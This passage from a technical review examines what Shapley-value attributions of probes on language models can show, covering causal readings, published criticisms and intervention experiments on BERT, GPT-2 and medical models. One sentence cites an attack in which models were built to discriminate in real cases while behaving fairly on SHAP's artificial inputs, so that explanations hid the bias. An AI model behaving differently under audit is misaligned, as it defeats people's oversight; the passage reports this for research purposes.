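Interventional removal adds noise from the background dataset. Even the formula for a linear probe's logit requires an estimate of each input's mean. With 100 background examples, the standard error of that mean is a tenth of the input's standard deviation, so the Shapley value is off by about 10% of its typical size. The formula doesn't sample coalitions, so only a larger background dataset can reduce this error.

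In experiments by Ding and colleagues, the choice of evaluation text affected which layers ranked lowest more than the number of coalitions did. With ten passages from BookCorpus, the three lowest-ranked layers of Llama 2 7B were 11, 21 and 23, whether the surrogate was trained on 5,000, 8,000, 10,000 or 15,000 coalitions. With 8,000 coalitions and ten passages from the C4 web collection, they were 11, 21 and 24. With ten passages from WikiText2 they were 11, 12 and 24, and with fifty from BookCorpus they were 12, 21 and 22. Removing any of these trios did similar damage, so the layers are probably close to tied. Evaluating more coalitions on the same ten passages would only rank them more precisely for those passages.

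## Which causal questions an attribution can answer

Even an exact Shapley value can mislead a reader who uses it to answer the wrong causal question. Suppose a probe predicts the gender of German nouns from BERT's activations, and the article before the noun receives most of the credit. A reader might conclude that changing the probe's input would change its output, that masking the article would make gender harder for a probe to predict, that BERT uses the article's gender when it predicts words, or that the article gives the noun its gender. The last conclusion is false, and each of the others requires a different experiment to test.

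### Four causal questions

| Question | Payoff | What the researcher changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing an input to the probe change the probe's output? | Output of a fixed probe | The probe's input, with interventional removal |
| Does changing a part of the network, or its input, change what a probe can read? | Accuracy of a probe retrained after each change | The part, during the forward pass, or the input text |
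| Does the network use the information in its own behaviour? | The network's own output | The information, inside the network |
| Does the word or feature cause the label in the world? | The label itself | The word or feature, in the world |

The table omits conditional removal and retraining on stored activations because they show what information the activations carry, not what effect a change would have.

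A payoff calculated from a network and a fixed dataset cannot show whether an input feature causes the label itself. Changing "der" to "die" in a German sentence may change the probe's prediction, but it doesn't change the noun's gender. Finding out what determines the label requires an experiment or prior knowledge of how the labels arise, such as the rules of German grammar.

### Information that the network ignores

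In the three-layer example, the Shapley values computed from the accuracy of retrained probes were 16.7 points each for layers A and B and 6.7 points for layer C. Suppose the network itself predicts the same label, and its later computation uses only A. Its accuracy is then 80% when A is intact and 50% when it isn't, whatever happens to B and C.

| Payoff, in points above chance | A | B | C | Sum |
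|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of retrained probes | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 40 |
| The network's own accuracy | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Layer B gets 16.7 points in the probe attribution, although ablating it doesn't change the network's behaviour. The sums differ because the probes also use C's flag, which the network never uses.

Even with more data or a better probe, Shapley values computed from probe accuracy can't show whether a network's later layers use B's information. Imagine two networks that are identical up to the layers the probe reads, where the later layers of one use B's information and those of the other do not. The probe receives the same activations from both, so its accuracy is the same for every coalition, and so are the Shapley values. This holds even if the researcher ablates heads or layers during the forward pass, as long as the payoff is the probe's accuracy.

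Switching to the network's own output is necessary but not enough. Ablating a head removes everything the head does, so a fall in the network's performance doesn't show that the network needed the head's information about tense in particular. To show that, the researcher would have to change only the tense information in the head's output.

Fekete and Bjerva want to know whether grammatical information is crucial to a language model or only a by-product of its training, but their payoff is the accuracy of a classifier they trained together with adapters. Ablating heads therefore shows which heads that classifier depends on, while BERT's own word predictions might depend on others. They considered causal mediation analysis, which edits the input text and measures how much of the effect on the model's own prediction passes through a given component. They rejected it because its word-level edits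 do not suit constructions such as island effects.

### The argument for a causal reading

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that interventional removal is causally correct for the function being explained. It distinguishes the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Features in the world may cause one another, and the label may cause the features, but the argument requires only that the numbers fed into the algorithm cause its output.

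Suppose someone sets the probe inputs in *S* to their actual values $h_S$ and lets the others vary as they usually do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, *do* marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. The expected output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(H)\mid do(H_S=h_S)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[g(h_S,H_{N\setminus S})\right]$$

The right-hand side is interventional removal. The equation doesn't require the inputs to be independent. Setting some inputs breaks their connection with the rest, but the rest keep their correlations with each other, so the researcher should draw all the missing values from the same background example. Lundberg and Lee justified this calculation as an approximation to conditional removal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the calculation is itself correct, and that bringing it closer to conditional removal makes it worse.

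The argument fits probes especially well because a researcher can feed any vector into a probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed call SHAP correlational because it describes a fixed model without intervening on it. That label is fair when SHAP on a probe is used to learn about the language model, but interventional values do describe causal effects on the probe's output.

The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add less support. They used linear functions, took $w_j(h_j-\mu_j)$ as the true contribution of each input, and found that interventional values came closer to it than conditional ones. But this formula is the interventional value, so the comparison measures estimation error and can't show which removal rule is right.

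When the players are components of a network, such as attention heads, Shapley values have a causal interpretation that doesn't depend on any argument about removed inputs. Each marginal contribution is the difference in probing performance between two networks that the researcher can run, one with a given head switched on and one with it switched off. The Shapley value is the average effect of switching that head on when a random set of the other heads is already on. Leave-one-out is no more causal, since it measures only one of these effects, and it can miss the contribution of a head that another head can replace.

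### What the average leaves out

A head's Shapley value is an average that consists mostly of the effects of removing it from networks already missing other heads. Among BERT's 144 heads, the effect of removing one head from the intact network has a weight of only 1/144. If removing a head lowers performance by 5 points in the intact network but makes no difference once any other head is missing, its Shapley value is about 0.03 points. The 5-point drop shows what the head does in normal operation, while the Shapley value is more relevant to what it could do if other heads failed.

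An average also hides how the players interact. Suppose a probe with a hidden layer reads two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The average output is 1/2, and knowing only one input leaves it at 1/2. On an example with inputs 1 and 0, the first input to join therefore adds nothing, and the second adds 1/2. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same function and gives each input a value of 1/4.

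A second probe outputs the average of input 1 and (1 − input 2). On the same example, it has the same output and Shapley values as the first, but it responds differently to changes in its inputs.

| | Exclusive-or | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each input | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output on the example (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Output after changing input 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output after changing input 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
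| Output after changing both | 1 | 0 |

Changing both inputs has no effect on the exclusive-or probe and the largest possible effect on the averaging probe. The Shapley values can't show this difference, but the pieces from the uniqueness argument can. For exclusive-or, the whole 0.5 is assigned to the pair, while for the average, each input has a piece of 0.25 and the pair has none. Publishing the pieces for pairs alongside the Shapley values would therefore prevent this confusion.

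A Shapley value can fail to predict the effect of a single change even when there is only one input and therefore no interactions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where *x* has a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the input's Shapley value is +2. Any change to *x* lowers the output, although a user might expect an increase to raise it because *x* is above its mean and has a positive Shapley value. The Shapley value compares the actual output with an average over the whole background, so it gives little information about how the output changes near *x* = 1.

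### Duplicates, impossible inputs and products

Kumar and colleagues argue that researchers face a dilemma in choosing a removal rule. With conditional removal, the values depend on whether an exact duplicate counts as a player. Values from retrained probes depend on this too in the three-layer example. Leaving out layer B, which only repeats A's cue, raises A's value from 16.7 to 35. It also lowers C's from 6.7 to 5, even though C carries the same flag and the best probe is as accurate as before.

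Activations contain many near-duplicates, which limits what Shapley values can show about probes. A researcher can reduce this problem by treating strongly correlated inputs as one player and reporting how much the values change under different groupings, but no grouping is right for every purpose.

The problem with interventional removal is that it can create impossible combinations of inputs, as described earlier. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against people in real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. This attack can't work with a linear probe, because the probe applies the same weights to every input.

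Kumar and colleagues also object to the Shapley values for functions that multiply their inputs, even when the inputs are independent and the two removal rules agree. If every input has a mean of zero, all of them receive equal shares of the product, whatever their sizes. For example, the inputs 10 and 0.1 have a product of 1, and each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Adding 1 to the smaller input raises the output to 11, while adding 1 to the larger raises it only to 1.1. The expected product stays at 0 until both inputs are known, so the equal split is a sensible answer to why the output is 1 instead of the average, 0, but it doesn't help anyone choose which input to change.

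They accept that the Shapley value matches common intuition for linear models. Of their mathematical objections, only the choice of players still matters for a linear probe's logit, because the weight that training puts on one input depends on which duplicates of it the probe also reads.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about predicting changes. The result concerns a user who sees the attributions for one example and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether its output rises or falls as a certain input increases. The theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the output minus its baseline average, and if the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input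 must get the attribution of its own function.

For these methods, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If sensitivity is the rule's lowest detection rate among models for which one hypothesis holds, and specificity its lowest rate of correct rejection among models for which the other holds, then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip that ignores the model achieves equality.

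The proof uses the fact that an attribution depends on the model's behaviour far from the example. For a model with one input, the attribution is the output minus the average output over the background. Changing the output at distant background values can move that average to any number without affecting how the output responds near the example. A model whose output rises near the example can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls there.

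This requires three conditions. The input must vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. The possible models must be flexible enough to combine either local behaviour with different behaviour elsewhere. Finally, the guarantee must hold for every such model.

A linear probe fails the flexibility condition because its slope is the same everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues state that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly. For SHAP, the weight is $w_j=\phi_j/(h_j-\mu_j)$, so anyone who knows an input's Shapley value, actual value and mean can recover the effect of any change to it. The Shapley value alone isn't sufficient, because an input below its mean has a negative Shapley value if its weight is positive, and an input at its mean has a Shapley value of zero whatever its weight.

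Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost all of them. In one task, they predicted that increasing an input would raise the output if the input's attribution exceeded a threshold. This rule doesn't account for whether the input is above or below its mean, so with SHAP it would do no better than chance even on a linear model whose inputs vary symmetrically around their means. Some of the failure on this task may therefore come from the rule. The other task was to predict whether the output was sensitive to an input at all, based on the size of the attribution, so this criticism doesn't apply there.

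The theorem is a serious warning for probes with a hidden layer, because a few neurons are enough to make the output bend between the example and the background. It describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case errors in a much simpler class of curves. For functions of the form $ax^n-x$ with a normally distributed $a$, the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ disagreed with the slope at least a quarter of the time, under a mild condition on the background. The theorem doesn't apply directly to heads that are either on or off, because a gate with two settings has no neighbourhood, but exclusive-or shows that a similar ambiguity exists for these heads.

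Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change of interest and observing the result. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations can show whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the features. By the same formula, five evaluations are enough for one feature. A probe takes little computation, so there is rarely a reason to infer the effect of a specific change from a Shapley value.

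### Inputs with the wrong importance

Another criticism uses small functions whose exact Shapley values seem plainly wrong. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. A set guarantees the prediction if fixing its inputs at their actual values means that no change to the other inputs can alter the prediction. They showed that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant input has a nonzero value.

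Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs and four equally likely combinations.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

On the example (1, 1), input 1 alone determines the output, so input 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only input 1 or both inputs are known, and 1.25 when only input 2 is known. Input 1 adds 0.25 when it joins first and −0.25 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is zero. Input 2 adds 0.5 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

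The inputs are independent, so conditional and interventional removal give the same attributions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that the problem extends beyond tables with a few entries to Boolean functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows the same for continuous functions with a limited rate of change.

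How much this matters depends on what the value should explain. SHAP divides the difference between the output and its average among the inputs, and input 2 helps explain that difference when input 1 is unknown. Relevance concerns which inputs guarantee the output. Even for a linear probe, SHAP can give an irrelevant input a nonzero value. In the earlier example of a noisy dimension, the informative dimension moved the score by 3 and the noisy one by 2, so the informative dimension alone guaranteed the predicted label. The noisy dimension was irrelevant to the label but had a SHAP value of +2 or −2.

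The critics have narrowed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed and suggests that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula and changes the payoff, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the payoff. The new payoff is 1 if the inputs in *S* guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this payoff, input 1 in the table above gets a value of 1 and input 2 gets 0. The noisy dimension also gets 0, as it did with the accuracy payoff.

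This repair is less useful for a probe with hundreds of hidden dimensions. If the dimensions can take any value, any dimension with a non-zero weight can reverse the label when it is left out of the coalition, because it can take an extreme value. Only a coalition with all of these dimensions then guarantees the prediction, so each gets the same share regardless of its weight. Létoffé and colleagues avoid such extremes for complex models by checking the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, but the Shapley values then depend on the sample.

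They compared the top-ranked features from their tool, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on 11 datasets, using a score that equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The average score was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris dataset, between 0.31 and 0.53 for two logistic regressions, and 0 for a network that classified handwritten digits. They report essentially no correlation between the tools, which is hard to reconcile with the decision tree's score. Even where the tools disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of their payoffs a researcher needs.

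### Adding knowledge of causes

Heskes and colleagues address the causal relations between features in the world, which Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave out. Causal Shapley values use the expected prediction if someone set the features in *S* and the features they influence changed accordingly. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Setting the season still has an indirect effect on the prediction because it changes the likely temperature, whereas setting the temperature does not change the season.

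*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) uses causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which players join. It averages only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. The original version combines this restriction with conditional removal.

The earlier example of two correlated inputs shows how these methods differ. The probe outputs input 1 and ignores input 2. The inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1. Each cell gives the attribution to input 1, then the attribution to input 2.

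| Relation between the inputs | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2 causes input 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Input 1 causes input 2 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Something else causes both | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |

Causal Shapley values credit input 2 only when it influences input 1, and that credit can be labeled an indirect effect. Asymmetric Shapley values give more of the credit to the root cause. But if the two inputs share a common cause, there is no causal order between them to impose, and conditional removal still credits an input that has no effect on the prediction.

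Both methods need information that the data alone don't provide. Causal Shapley values need at least a partial causal graph, and asymmetric values need at least a partial ordering, to which they can be very sensitive. When Heskes and colleagues assume in the exclusive-or example that input 1 comes before input 2, with no influence between them, the asymmetric values change from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Even with a correct graph, causal Shapley values explain only the model's prediction. If the model has learned a misleading correlation, they show how features affect the mistaken prediction, not what causes the label.

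### Can the order of the layers serve as a causal graph?

The causal graph inside a network is known because the architecture specifies which calculations feed into which. How much this helps depends on which players receive the Shapley values.

Causal Shapley values equal interventional ones when the players are hidden dimensions of one layer. The network computes these dimensions in parallel from the layer below, so they have common causes but don't influence one another, and setting one leaves the others unchanged. The same is true of SAE features that an autoencoder computes from one activation vector.

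For whole layers, the causal graph is a chain, but the result is trivial. Suppose the probe reads the last layer, and each player is one layer's output at all tokens. Setting any layer's output to its actual value fixes everything the network calculates afterwards, including the probe's input. Every non-empty coalition therefore has the full payoff, so all layers receive equal causal Shapley values. Asymmetric Shapley values give all the credit to the first layer.

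Layer order is more informative with retrained probes, because their power is limited and their accuracy therefore depends on how readable the information is. If layers can be added only from first to last, only one order is possible, and each layer's asymmetric value is the accuracy it adds to a probe on all the layers below. In the four-layer example, these values are 20, 10, 6 and 4 points. They show where the property first becomes readable, and computing them takes only one new probe per layer. Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, so heads have only a partial order, and one would average over the possible orders within each layer.

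Word order can't play the same role, because an effect can come before its cause in a sentence, as a German article comes before the noun that determines its gender.

The order of layers also doesn't show which information the network uses. In the three-layer example, if A joins before B, B gets a value of zero because A has already supplied the cue. Later computation might still use B's copy and not A's. B's zero would then be as misleading about the network's behaviour as the 16.7 points were when the network used only A.

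## Experiments that compare attributions with interventions

Early experiments tested whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it. They examined whole properties, such as part of speech, rather than single neurons or features.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed one property at a time from BERT's final vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words. A probe was 85.1% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing that information only changed word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. When BERT had to predict a masked word, as in its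 pre-training, the removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so the model may use the information slightly.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. The phrase example is better evidence, because this comparison covers only six properties and a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Their removal method can also do too much damage. It deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove grammatical relations, and deleting 738 random directions was enough to cut word prediction accuracy to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two methods that are more targeted. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which would be 41 for grammatical relations, and LEACE is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

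Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the training task instead. They trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pre-trained word vectors. With randomly initialised word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8% respectively, still above chance.

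Both studies tested a property as a whole. A Shapley value measures only one player's contribution, so the matching experiment is to change players one at a time and see whether those with larger values have larger effects.

### SHAP values and steering in GPT-2 Small

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran this experiment with the probe described earlier, which predicts the sentiment of film reviews from layer-7 SAE features of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). They took the features from the last token of each sentence in the SST-2 dataset. The linear probe was 76.1% accurate and gave non-zero weights to about 1,400 of the 32,768 features. For the comparison, they kept the 116 of these that were active on at least 5% of the validation sentences. A second probe, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, used only those 116 features and was 73.5% accurate.

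For each probe, they averaged every feature's signed SHAP value over 2,000 held-out sentences, with 100 training sentences as the background. They then changed the features one at a time inside GPT-2. Ablation set a feature to zero, and steering added an amount proportional to the feature's usual activation. The outcome was GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" as the next word minus its logit for "awful". Because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, they compared each run with one in which the vector passed through the autoencoder unedited.

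The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the effect of steering at the last token. An asterisk marks the correlations that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Weight, linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| SHAP, nonlinear probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
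| Integrated Gradients, nonlinear probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input, nonlinear probe | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Weight size, nonlinear probe | −0.011 | not applicable |

Features with larger average SHAP values tended to have larger effects on GPT-2, but the relation was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28, which accounts for 7% to 8% of the variation in the ranks. The sign of the average SHAP value did not predict whether steering would favour "wonderful" or "awful", but the sign and size of the linear probe's raw weight predicted this moderately well.

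The experiment tests whether an attribution of the probe carries over to GPT-2's own behaviour, so these low correlations don't mean that SHAP was wrong about the probe.

Even the correlation with effect size may partly result from the experiment's design. Features with large typical activations tend to have large SHAP values, and they were also steered more strongly, because the steering was proportional to typical activation. Ranking the features by activation size alone would show how much of the 0.256 remains to be explained. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with equal steering strength for each feature, but only on 20 features, which is too few to determine whether activation size explains the correlation.

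The paper reports that four of the eight tests on the linear probe survived correction. Three of those four are the same correlation of 0.256, because SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input coincide on a linear probe. Only four of the eight tests are distinct, and two of those survived, which is the count in the paper's discussion. The duplicates don't affect the correction here. It multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, so the SHAP *p*-value is multiplied by 8/4 with the duplicates and by 4/2 without them.

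The result for the linear probe also held when they steered at every token instead of only the last (a correlation of 0.241), but the correlation for the nonlinear probe dropped to 0.210 and was no longer significant. They also drew 20 of the 116 features at random, ten times, and none of the 150 tests survived correction. They take this as a sign that the findings depend on which features are drawn, but low power is enough to explain it. With 20 features, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be significant even without correction, and the average over the ten draws for SHAP on the linear probe was 0.264, almost the same as on all 116.

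On the nonlinear probe, where the three attribution methods can differ, they agreed with one another much more than with the interventions. The correlations between their rankings were 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input. All three explain the same probe and compare each activation with the same background data, so any difference between the probe and GPT-2 affects all of them. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that a feature matters in GPT-2.

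### Why an average SHAP value loses its sign

Part of SHAP's failure to predict direction follows from the averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed do not make this argument, but it can be derived from their formula. For a linear probe, the average signed value of feature *j* is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\left(\bar h_j^{\,\text{eval}}-\bar h_j^{\,\text{back}}\right)$$

The two means are the feature's average activation over the evaluation sentences and over the background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected difference is zero. What remains is sampling error. If the feature's activation has standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of its average value is

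$$|w_j|\,\sigma_j\sqrt{\frac{1}{2000}+\frac{1}{100}}\approx 0.10\,|w_j|\,\sigma_j$$

About 95% of this variance comes from the 100 background sentences. $\Phi_j$ has the same sign as the weight if the evaluation mean happens to exceed the background mean, and the opposite sign otherwise. So even if every weight correctly predicted the direction in which its feature pushes GPT-2, the sign of the average SHAP value would be right only about half the time.

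The size of $\Phi_j$ does keep some information, because it scales with $|w_j|\sigma_j$. That matches the results for the linear probe, where SHAP weakly predicted the size of the effect but not its direction. By contrast, the raw weight is the natural prediction for a steering experiment, because steering adds to a feature's activation, which changes the probe's logit by the weight times the amount added.

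The average also tends to zero for SHAP on a nonlinear probe. Swapping an example with a background sentence reverses the sign of every Shapley value for the difference between their outputs, and when both come from the same distribution, the two orders are equally likely, so the values cancel on average. They need not cancel for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on a nonlinear probe, because Xie and Al-Moubayed used a single average baseline for those methods. Both methods also failed to predict direction on the nonlinear probe, so averaging may not fully explain their failure.

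A larger evaluation set would only bring the averages closer to zero. One remedy is to average each feature's SHAP values over only the sentences in which it is active. Most SAE features are zero most of the time, so an active feature is usually above its mean, and its SHAP value on a linear probe then has the same sign as its weight.

### Values for single sentences

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared average SHAP values with SHAP values for single sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they selected the 20 features with the largest values for that sentence and the 20 with the largest average values. They ablated each feature and correlated both kinds of value with the effects of ablation.

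| Features compared | Outcome | Probe | Single-sentence SHAP | Average SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | Size | Linear | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| All candidates | Size | Nonlinear | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Active ones only | Size | Linear | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Active ones only | Size | Nonlinear | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Active ones only | Direction | Linear | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Active ones only | Direction | Nonlinear | 0.094 | −0.438 |

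With all candidates included, the single-sentence values predicted the size of the effect better than the average values did in every one of the 100 sentences. Unlike the average values, they reflect which features are active in a given sentence. This matters because many features with large average values were inactive, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Among active features, the advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the nonlinear one. Single-sentence values still captured more than activation. When Xie and Al-Moubayed kept all the candidates and controlled for the strength of each activation, the values' correlation with effect size was 0.18 for the linear probe and 0.15 for the nonlinear one.

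Single-sentence SHAP values still predicted direction better than averaged values when only active features were included. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that single-sentence values carry directional information that averaging removes. For the linear probe, that information is probably just the sign of the weight. Correlating the weights with the effects on the same sentences would show whether single-sentence SHAP values add any information beyond the weights.

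The negative correlations for average SHAP do not establish that it is systematically wrong, even though the *p*-values for the gap between the two kinds of value are below 10<sup>−14</sup>. All 100 sentences share one set of average values, and the signs of those values depend mostly on one draw of 100 background sentences. If that draw gave a few prominent features the wrong sign, the error would recur in every sentence where they are active. Both probes used the same background, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Repeating the analysis with new background samples would show whether the correlation stays negative or varies around zero.

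### Inserted and deleted words

A low correlation might mean that the attribution fails or that the experiment can't detect a good one. To check whether the experiment could detect a known change in sentiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed built 100 pairs of sentences by either deleting a sentence's only sentiment word or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the outcome measure responds to sentiment, though not reliably.

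They then tested whether each score could distinguish features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen features. Single-sentence SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions and 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. The linear probe's weights had an AUROC of 0.610 for insertions and 0.503 for deletions. They also ablated the features in the edited sentence to measure how much each one contributed to the edit's effect. These contributions correlated with single-sentence SHAP at 0.536 for insertions and 0.254 for deletions.

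Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of a feature's influence better than its absence. However, the insertions and deletions also differ in position. The added clause always comes at the end of the sentence, directly before the full stop whose vector the probe reads, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere. The inserted word may have been easier to find because it was close to the full stop. Running the insertion pairs in reverse, so that the added clause is deleted, would keep the position the same.

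A second reason for caution about the AUROC of 0.792 is that average SHAP values, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792. Part of the success may therefore come from features that change often regardless of the edit. Ranking features by how often they are active would be a useful baseline.

The study is a preprint covering one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. It measures only the model's preference between two words, so a feature that affects how GPT-2 continues a review in other ways would count as having no effect. The results give a reason to distrust averaged SHAP values as a guide to what a network uses, but much weaker support for a general estimate of how far those values fail.

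### Neurons that predict false medical answers

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in larger models, without using Shapley values. They tested each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions from four medical datasets. They trained linear probes on the feed-forward neurons of one layer to predict whether an answer would be false, and the probes reached an AUROC between 0.767 and 0.863. They also scored each neuron by how well it separated true from false answers on its own. Probes on the best-scoring neurons outperformed probes on random neurons only when they used fewer than about 50 neurons. In every model, a probe on 500 random neurons came within 0.007 of the best result, as one would expect if the information is spread across many neurons.

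They then tried to correct the answers by steering at the layer where the probe worked best. They steered the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output. They also steered along the main direction of variation in the activations and along the difference between the average activations for false and true answers. Steering the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 comparisons between targeted and control steering was significant after correction.

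Some of these comparisons had little chance of success. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 false answers on one dataset, so the test set, a fifth of the data, would contain about 18. Vankadaru and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the interventions were not too weak, because stronger steering did not change the proportion of correct answers either. Their argument would be more convincing with a positive control, such as an intervention at the same layer that is known to change answers. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the network does not use the signal or the steering method has little effect on anything.

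The probes may also have scored well by recognising the type of question instead of detecting false answers. The reported AUROCs pool the four datasets, which have very different rates of false answers. For Meditron, the rate is 74% on one dataset of exam questions and 5% on a set of automatically generated questions about research articles. The published counts are enough to calculate the AUROC of a classifier that uses only the dataset each question comes from.

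| Model | Probe | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the dataset explains almost all of the result. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested on a single dataset, these two models' probes scored only 0.58 to 0.61 on the two large sets of exam questions. If neurons mark the type of question, there is little reason to expect that steering them would correct answers. Llama-3.1 is a fairer test because its probes scored 0.79 and 0.86 on the same two datasets, and targeted steering had no significant advantage there either. This supports the claim that a readable signal need not be a useful place to intervene, but not all 16 combinations are strong evidence for it.

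### Tracing a probe's score back through the network

One can also trace a probe's result to features in earlier layers instead of dividing it among the probe's inputs. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this by adapting a method that usually explains why a model predicts a particular next token. The method replaces each feed-forward sublayer with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the sublayer's output from a small number of active features. In the version they used, features from one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

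The tracing then works as follows.

1. Train a linear probe for a concept. Its direction is the average activation for positive examples minus the average for negative ones.
2. Run a prompt and hold the attention weights, the normalisation and the other nonlinear steps at their values for that prompt. The rest of the calculation is linear.
3. For each active feature, calculate how far its output moves the final vector along the probe's direction, and do the same for its effects on other features.
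4. Keep the features that together account for 80% of the total effect.

In the frozen network, the features' direct contributions to the score add up. If the players are the features' activations and removing a feature means setting its activation to zero, these contributions are also the features' Shapley values, for the same reason as in the linear formula. But in the real network, removing an early feature changes attention and activates or silences later features, so the traced contributions are predictions that need to be confirmed by an intervention.

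Palit and colleagues made two graphs for each prompt, one traced from the probe's score and one from the predicted next token. They then ablated the features found only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. The table shows the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, the percentage of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Concept | No ablation | Probe graph only | Token graph only | Both graphs |
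|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
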